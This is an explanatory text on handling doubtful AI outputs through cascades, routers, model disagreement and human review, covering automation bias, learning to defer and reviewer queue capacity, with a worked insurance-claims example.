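Any of these fallbacks has to do better than the original model on the same doubtful cases. In the insurer's daily figures, the model was wrong on 860 of the 3,000 referred claims, so a replacement has to be right on more than 71% of them. Its accuracy on all claims is a poor guide, because most of the easy ones score above the threshold and are never referred.

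### Rules and cautious defaults

Suppose the insurer has a rule based on the garage's invoice that is wrong on 15% of all claims. Referred claims often have odd or missing paperwork, so the rule might be wrong on 35% of those. Using it on the referred claims would raise the number of errors among them from 860 to 1,050. A cruder rule that is wrong on 25% of claims of every kind would lower the number from 860 to 750.

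Simple methods sometimes do better on the cases that a more sophisticated model handles badly. On the multilingual customer messages that Khan and K S used, off-the-shelf decision models chose the right department 61% to 77% of the time. A basic classifier that looks only at which words a message contains got 91.9%. But it had been trained on examples of the task, and a multilingual model trained on such examples reached 96.6%, so much of the advantage probably came from the examples. A language model wrote all the messages, and real customers' messages may be less tidy.

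A cautious default takes the same action in every doubtful case. It can be worthwhile even if it is wrong more often than the model, provided its mistakes cost less. Suppose the default is to pay small claims, and the model proposes refusing one with a 60% chance of being right. If a wrongful refusal costs £300 and a wrongful payment costs £100, the expected cost is 0.4 × £300 = £120 for refusing and 0.6 × £100 = £60 for paying. As with a threshold, though, fraudsters may learn the default and tailor their claims to it.

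### Asking for more information, or trying again

The best remedy depends on why the output is doubtful. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, which vary between attempts, from systematic errors, which recur. They suggest matching the remedy to the type of error, since drawing more samples may reduce random errors but leave shared systematic errors unchanged. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, but it is a sensible way to choose a remedy.

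Asking for more information helps when a missing fact would settle the case. A new photograph may be enough if the first one of an invoice is blurred, but it won't help if the model misunderstands an exclusion in the policy. Requests also cause delay, and some customers never reply. If the insurer queried all 3,000 referred claims and a fifth of the customers gave up, 600 claims a day would end without a decision.

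Retrieval, which means searching documents or the web for relevant text, can supply a fact that the model lacks, but the second attempt then depends on the quality of the search results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave AI agents misleading search results. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, corrupting only the first result caused a large share of the total damage. GPT-4o handled one bad result much better but still failed when the misleading results continued. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle misleading results better.

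Retrying with no new information is less promising. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) found that two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, tended to make their first mistake at the same stage of a problem each time they attempted it. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

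*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers left in a conversation can steer models into mistakes, even on problems where they started out very confident. A system that retries a case should therefore pass on the original case and any new documents, but leave out the rejected answer.

### Model cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first and pays for a stronger one only when it seems necessary. An early version for language models was FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Chen and colleagues. The usual steps are:

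1. The small model answers the case, and the system computes a confidence score.
2. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system releases the answer.
3. Otherwise, it escalates the case, meaning that it sends the original input to the large model.
4. The large model's answer replaces the small one's, or goes to a person if it is doubtful too.

Every case pays for the small model, and escalated cases pay for both:

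average cost = cost of small model + share escalated × cost of large model

If the small model costs 1 unit per case, the large one costs 20, and 25% of cases escalate, the average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 units per case. That is 70% less than sending every case to the large model.

The error rate follows from the same formula as for human review, with the large model in the reviewer's place. If the small model errs on 3% of the cases it keeps and the large one on 20% of those it receives:

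total error = 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0725, or 7.25%

The large model's 20% error rate on the cases passed to it is easy to misestimate. Suppose it would err on only 2% of the cases that the small model keeps. Its error rate over all cases would then be 6.5%, which is what a published benchmark would show. An operator who put 6.5% into the formula instead of 20% would expect a total error of 3.9%, about half the true rate.

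In this example the cascade has a slightly higher error rate than the large model alone, 7.25% compared with 6.5%. Both give the same answers on escalated cases, so the whole difference comes from the cases the small model keeps. A cascade can be more accurate than its large model only if the small model is more accurate than the large one on those cases. More often, the operator accepts slightly lower accuracy to save a lot of money.

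Khan Academy, an online education provider, measured this trade-off in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026). The study replayed 2,100 real decisions about whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea through cascades that used the small model's stated confidence. Three experts had labelled each decision. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

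| Small and large model | Escalated | Small alone | Cascade | Large alone | Saving against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The large models also did worse on the escalated cases. Opus had a kappa of 0.819 overall but only 0.471 on the cases that Haiku passed to it, still well above Haiku's 0.211 on the same cases.

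The results depended heavily on the quality of the confidence score. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so nearly half of its cases escalated. Flash-Lite used only three distinct confidence values, almost all near the top of the scale, and no threshold brought its cascade close to the large model's accuracy. The choice of small model mattered at least as much. Haiku on its own cost $1.64 per thousand decisions and agreed with the experts at least as well as the whole GPT cascade, which cost about $3.50. Operators should therefore compare small models before building a system around one.

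Escalated cases also take longer, because both models process them in turn. With the GPT pair, the median time fell from 3.4 seconds to 1.2, but the slowest 5% of decisions still took at least 10.5 seconds, nearly as long as with the large model alone. All these results come from four mathematics problems, so the savings could be quite different elsewhere.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

A low score shows that the small model may be wrong, but the operator needs to know whether the large model would be right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call it a rescue when the large model corrects the small one and a harm when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The value of escalating a case is:

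expected gain = P(small wrong, large right) − P(small right, large wrong)

If the budget allows a fixed number of escalations, choosing the cases with the highest expected gain in accuracy provably gives the highest expected accuracy overall. Escalating a case that both models would get wrong doesn't improve accuracy, however doubtful the first answer is.

On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was right 61.8% of the time and the 8-billion version 68.9%. The larger model corrected the smaller one's answer on 12.4% of the questions (rescues), which was only about a third of the smaller model's errors. It also got 5.3% of the questions wrong that the smaller model had answered correctly (harms).

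Wang and colleagues trained one predictor for rescues and another for harms. They report 69.4% accuracy after escalating half the questions, slightly better than the large model alone. However, some of their figures conflict. They report that 55% of the escalated questions were rescues, which would be 27.5% of all questions, more than twice the number of rescues in the test. Their proof does not depend on the 55% figure, but the measured benefit needs replicating.

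In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (November 2026), Bao, Cui and colleagues asked whether one model's uncertainty shows how hard a question is for other models. They defined difficulty as the share of seven other models that got the question wrong. One of the better signals was how often a model's answers disagreed when the researchers reworded the question in seven ways. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, this disagreement rate had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for the average uncertainty of the model's tokens. The relationship held even among questions the model answered correctly.

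They then compared two weaker models, Gemma and Phi, with GPT-5.4 on 200 questions.

| Difficulty | Weaker models right (average) | GPT-5.4 right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 33% | +33 |
| Hard | 23% | 69% | +46 |
| Easy | 61% | 92% | +31 |
| Easiest | 100% | 94% | −6 |

Escalation helped most on questions of medium difficulty. The 0% and 100% figures suggest that the weaker models' own results helped determine the difficulty groups, which would exaggerate the contrast at both ends. The pattern still fits the idea of rescues and harms, since the large model often fails on the hardest questions and has nothing to correct on the easiest.

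Bao and colleagues turned this into a routing rule that escalates a case only if the consistency of the small model's answers to the rewordings falls between two thresholds. They tested it on 280 questions, with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 as the small models and GPT-5.5 as the large one. The rule beat the best alternative method by 0.29 and 0.32 points with Qwen and by 0.71 and 4.36 points with Phi. One question is worth 0.36 points, so three of the four gains amount to two questions or fewer. In three of the four comparisons, the best alternative was escalating questions at random.

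The signal is also expensive. In the example with costs of 1 and 20, seven extra runs of the small model would raise the average cost from 6 units to 13, not counting the cost of writing the rewordings. Most of these gains would be far too small to justify the extra cost.

### Is a second model a second opinion?

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than people often assume, because the models' mistakes are not independent. Consider two models that each err on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so about 2% of their shared answers would be wrong. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.4, and they chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, about 8% of their shared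 answers would be wrong.

Those assumptions are close to what researchers have measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
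| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were again substantially correlated. Models from the same company, with the same basic architecture or of similar size tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. This is a problem for cascades, because the strongest candidates for a second stage may be the least independent of the first model.

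Random guessing is arguably too low a bar, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone and two people working separately would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this. For each pair among 38 newer models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Even with this adjustment, pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance. The excess averaged 9% to 17% of the maximum possible, and was smaller for pairs whose writing was less similar by a measure based on file compression. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models with less similar writing makes a combined system more accurate.

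Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

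Other work shows the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to tell which. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasts are a special case, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

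*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how shared errors affect a cascade that grades texts against written criteria. The first stage was Jev, the commercial decision model, and the second was one of three fast, low-priced language models. On the 84 errors where Jev was most confident, the language models repeated its mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed with each other on most of these items, so some of the supposed mistakes are open to argument.

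None of the cascades that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the threshold. But on seven of the nine sets of texts, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. Errors that both models share and the first makes with high confidence are a particular problem, because a cascade never escalates them and the second model would usually have missed them anyway.

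Two models from the same company may be especially likely to share errors. *CritICL* (2026) found that smaller and larger models within a family had very similar rankings of mistake types by frequency, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. A larger model can still make each kind of mistake less often, and in Burleigh's test all three large models did better than the smaller models in their families. Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as Kim and colleagues' results show. Giving the second model information that the first lacked, such as the policy document, may reduce shared errors more than switching suppliers.

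The operator can measure all this by labelling a sample of referred cases and running both models on them. Suppose that, of 200 referred claims, the second model corrects 40 that the first got wrong and gets 15 wrong that the first got right, a net reduction of 25 errors. If the models were equally good, the difference would typically be about 7, so 25 is much larger than chance would explain. If the second model corrected only 20 and still got 15 wrong that the first got right, the difference of 5 could easily be luck, and the insurer would have little reason to pay for the second model.

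### Routers, and the launch of GPT-5

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so the operator does not pay for a failed first attempt and the user does not wait for two models in turn. However, the router has less information to base its choice on, because it has only the request and no answer to score.

OpenAI deployed a router to ChatGPT's very large user base in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

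Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the GPT-5 router was out of action for "a chunk of the day" at launch and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In the fuller statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to change how the router chose between models and to show more clearly which model was answering.

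Unusually for an outage, ChatGPT kept answering. Altman's description suggests that questions that needed the reasoning model were going to the fast one. A monitor that checks only whether replies arrive would have missed this. An operator can catch such a fault by tracking the share of requests each model receives and by regularly sending a few hard test questions that should reach the reasoning model.

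Apart from the routing fault, many users disliked what they saw as a lack of control, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Some also suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI said it had fixed the faulty routing, and it brought back an older model for paying customers. It also let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes, The Decoder reported.

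In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing routing by subject. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional messages might go to a model designed to handle them with more care, with the model chosen separately for each message. Routing can therefore depend on the stakes of a request as well as its apparent difficulty.

That December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* linked the change to people's expectation that faster service is better. OpenAI still uses escalation in ChatGPT's voice mode, which since September 2026 has been able to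 call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, with the user choosing the model and how much it reasons, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

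## Passing doubtful cases to a person

A human reviewer, like a second model, is worth using only if the reviewer does better than the first model on the cases referred. A confidence threshold refers a case whenever the model is unsure, no matter how hard a person would find it. A comparison rule instead refers a case when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

Suppose the insurer knew both probabilities for four kinds of claim:

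| Claim | Model right | Reviewer right | Threshold of 0.80 | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary windscreen | 97% | 95% | Accept | Accept |
| Unusual policy exclusion | 60% | 90% | Refer | Refer |
| Hail damage of uncertain date | 60% | 55% | Refer | Accept |
| Garage that staff know to overcharge | 85% | 98% | Accept | Refer |

The rules give different answers for the hail claim because it is hard for both the model and the reviewer. Referring it takes up a reviewer's time and lowers the chance of a right decision. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and a doctor who is even worse, and recommends leaving the decision to the model. The insurer might do better to ask for a dated photograph than to rely on either the model or the reviewer.

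### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer, because the model learns which cases to pass on from records of how people decided. The training objective is the error of the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as:

L = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's. The function r(x) is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and 1(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true. So the model's mistakes count on the cases it keeps, and the person's mistakes count on the rest. The error is lowest if the system refers a case whenever:

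P(person right | x) ≥ P(model right | x)

If a review costs R and a wrong decision costs C, passing a case to a reviewer is worthwhile only when the reviewer's probability of error is lower than the model's by more than R/C. This is Chow's rule with a reviewer error rate that varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer does equally well on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection, so a confidence threshold is enough.

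In practice, Mozannar and Sontag add "refer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it with this penalty:

penalty = −log p(right answer) − 1(m = y) × log p(refer)

The second term rewards the model for referring cases that the person got right. Training the two decisions together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that people handle badly.

They tested this on small photographs, using real annotators' past labels to simulate a person who was right about 95% of the time. The combined system was right on 96.3% of images, compared with 95.1% for a system that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately. But the combined system referred 48% of the images to the person, while the other system referred 21%. The objective they used did not account for the person's time, so the extra accuracy came with more than twice as much human work.

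A system can be unfair even when its reviewer is fair. In a test of offensive-tweet detection, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were flagged. The rate for tweets in African-American English exceeded the rate for other tweets by 0.23 with the model alone, 0.03 with a simulated reviewer, and 0.45 when the system chose between the two by confidence.

Learning to defer also needs data that few organisations have. The insurer's reviewers see only referred claims, so their accuracy on the others is unknown. Many organisations record the reviewer's decision as the right answer, which would make every reviewer look perfect. The insurer would need reviewers to decide a random sample of claims without the model, and someone else to check their decisions.

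### Do people decide as if there were no AI?

Simulations of referral usually combine a model's answers with decisions that people made earlier without AI help. This assumes that someone who reads "the model defers to you" will decide as they would if no AI were present.

Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with their 259 clinicians, who worked in nine US states. They wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right diagnoses.

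Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every condition. Another 134 saw scores for some conditions and, for the rest, a message that the model had deferred to them. Before starting, this second group had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the model predicted the condition was present.

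The researchers withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong. The results for those 28 were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives: treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives: did not treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

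Withholding the predictions removed the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. The paper reports no test of the 5-point gain from withholding. Undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition, so the rise in false negatives matters even if overall accuracy is about the same.

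Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. Clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so making them consider each one was not enough to prevent the problem.

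Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the harm from withholding predictions. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools at work, the false-negative rate was 35% without AI and 37% when predictions were withheld. Among the other 181, it rose from 30% to 43%. However, the study was too small to test differences between subgroups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

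The study's main limitation is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so that they could separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the confidence score. A real score would let through some wrong predictions and withhold many correct ones, as Alves and Vermeersch's probe did. The study therefore shows how clinicians react to this kind of message, but it probably overstates how much a real system would gain by withholding predictions. The clinicians also answered through an online survey and had little training on the tool. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the baseline.

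An earlier experiment found that telling people a model had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all the images, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder.

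Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall. Compared with showing no message, showing only a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while showing only a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so correct predictions had less room to help.

The results may differ because Bondi and colleagues hid the model's only output, while the clinicians saw some predictions and not others. The tasks and the people also differed, and Bondi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other settings. An operator therefore has to test the message with its own reviewers.

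### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how well people catch different kinds of error. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures presented as AI extractions from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those where spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. Surface errors like wrong digits are also the easiest for ordinary software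 to check, so operators may most need human reviewers for the errors that reviewers often miss.

People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A screen that makes disagreeing slower than agreeing is a poor choice where missed errors do more harm than false alarms.

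Some of the evidence may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on work like their own. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study are a partial counterexample, since they regularly treat such patients and their accuracy still fell 12 points when they saw wrong predictions.

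People can also give AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after being shown GPT-4o's calibrated probability. When that probability was above 0.69 or below 0.33, they would have done better by following it. The researchers attribute this to people's overconfidence in their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without them.

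These findings are compatible, because a reviewer who cannot tell which predictions are right will follow some bad ones and reject some good ones. For a system with a working confidence score, the findings support letting the model decide the cases where it is confident and being careful about showing reviewers its answer on the rest.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly on doubtful cases in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built a fact-checking model that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict, and ran it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checking model's confidence score was the share of up to 50 samples that gave the same verdict.

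The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the workers were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Sending only those 280 sentences to people raised the whole system's accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the model's output to separate groups of workers. On the doubtful sentences, search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict, which these workers did not see, was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for workers without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than those without help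 when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this.

When reviewers saw only the evidence and a majority vote decided each doubtful sentence, the whole system reached 91.3%. More than half of the model's original errors, about 125 of 236, were in sentences above the threshold, which no reviewer would have seen.

The best display changed as people gained practice. By a later round, unaided workers' individual accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing workers the evidence no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working unaided. An operator should therefore repeat the test as reviewers gain experience.

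Showing reviewers the confidence score seems to make little difference on doubtful cases. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when those people saw the model's probability for each statement and 74.7% when they did not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of workers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In yes-or-no decisions, doubtful cases usually have mid-range scores.

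This suggests that the insurer should show the reviewer the invoice, the photographs and the relevant policy clause, but withhold the proposed decision at least until the reviewer has made one. The remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include recording an independent judgement first, showing a range instead of a single figure, and requiring a reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. These steps take time, so they suit a short list of doubtful claims better than a long queue of routine ones.

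### Attention when most cases are routine

People put in less effort when an AI seems sure. In the first fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent about 40% less time on statements where GPT-4o's probability was close to 1 than on those where it was 0.5, though this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a larger effect in a study of 181 recruiters assessing 44 job applications. According to an account by Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none.

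The mix of cases also affects how people judge each one. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, gave three radiologists 758 old mammograms, half from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The original readers, working in ordinary screening where cancer is rare, had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The three radiologists caught 81% but cleared only 67%. They also lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original readers had, so the mix may not explain the whole difference.

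Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer in the queue. If the insurer raised its threshold and referred 6,000 claims a day instead of 3,000, the share of wrong ones would fall from 29% to at most 17%. Reviewers who had caught 80% of the errors might then catch a smaller share, even if they had time to read every claim.

A reviewer's accuracy can stay high even after they stop reading carefully. If 98% of the proposals in a queue are right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. The operator can detect this by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 40 out of 50 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, give or take about 6 points. The test cases should include errors of judgement as well as wrong digits, and the operator must remove them before any claims are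 paid.

### Does human review only shift the blame?

Many rules for AI, including the EU's AI Act, rely on human oversight. Critics argue that this oversight often protects the organisation more than the people affected. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies require of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way of governing AI output in high-loss fields, cites both Elish and Green.

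The argument has three steps:

1. Organisations adopt AI systems that are usually right, so the remaining errors are rare and hard to spot.
2. Reviewers therefore seldom improve on the system's decisions.
3. The reviewer still approves each decision, and so takes responsibility for errors that they had little chance of catching.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) presented the first two steps to participants, then asked them to design a better screen for overseeing automated grading.

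The second step is too strong when a confidence score selects the cases. In both fact-checking studies, reviewers improved on the AI alone by 1.6 points because they decided only the cases where it was weak. Bondi and colleagues describe a child-maltreatment hotline where staff recognised many of a risk model's mistakes. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in social policy, estimates that workers and an algorithm together would be fairer and more efficient than the algorithm alone.

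The critics' case may grow stronger as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on people's accuracy to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best design would still send a much smaller but substantial share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. That estimate is based on online workers checking statements from Wikipedia. Reviewers who know things the model does not, such as a garage's reputation, could remain useful for longer.

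Alternatively, people can decide first and have the AI look for their mistakes. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to help flag possible errors in disability benefit decisions. This keeps the AI's answer out of the first decision, but it saves less labour, and the person who checks the flagged errors may still defer to the AI.

Better accuracy does not answer the objection about blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control: the system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. An insurance claims system meets neither condition if its reviewer has 20 seconds per claim, no access to the policy and a manager who discourages overrides. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the Center for Democracy &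 Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, covers AI in public benefits. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, it calls for adequate resources, clear interfaces and human decision-making from a system's design onwards.

An operator can check whether its reviewers have real control by recording what each one saw, how long they spent, how often they disagreed with the system and whether their decision stood. If reviewers' disagreement almost never changes an outcome, the operator is making the decisions and should be held responsible for them.

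## When more cases are referred than people can review

Reviewers with the authority to change decisions also need time to make them. A review team works as a queue. Its arrival rate is the number of cases that come in per hour, and its service rate is the number that one reviewer finishes per hour. Utilisation is the share of the team's capacity in use:

utilisation = arrival rate / (number of reviewers × service rate)

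Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims an hour over a ten-hour day and refers 30% of them to 16 reviewers, who can each handle 20 an hour. Utilisation is then 300 / (16 × 20), or 94%.

That seems to leave 6% to spare, but claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A team with plenty of slack clears each bunch of claims before the next one arrives. Near full use, the bunches pile up. The standard formula for random arrivals and variable review times gives these long-run averages for 16 reviewers:

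| Referred claims per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 75% | 9 seconds |
| 300 | 94% | 2 minutes |
| 310 | 97% | 5 minutes |
| 315 | 98% | 11 minutes |

The average wait doubles when claims rise from 310 an hour to 315. At 320 an hour, the wait has no stable average because the backlog tends to keep growing.

Now suppose a storm brings in unfamiliar claims and referrals rise from 30% to 45%. The team receives 450 claims an hour, finishes 320 and falls behind by 130. After ten hours, 1,300 claims are waiting, and the newest will wait about four hours. Even if referrals then drop back to 300 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 claims an hour and takes 65 working hours to clear.

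Staffing for the average load is not enough, because a workload that balances over a month may not balance on a given day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore caps the number of cases each reviewer receives in each batch, such as a working day.

### Why referrals surge together

If each of the 1,000 hourly claims had an independent 30% chance of referral, the number referred would stay between about 270 and 330 in 95% of hours, and 450 would practically never happen. But a hailstorm produces hundreds of photographs of a kind the model has rarely seen, and their scores fall below the threshold in the same few hours. The storm is a common cause of these referrals, and it may also reduce the number of reviewers available if some can't get to work.

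### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large area. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars driving there at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026).

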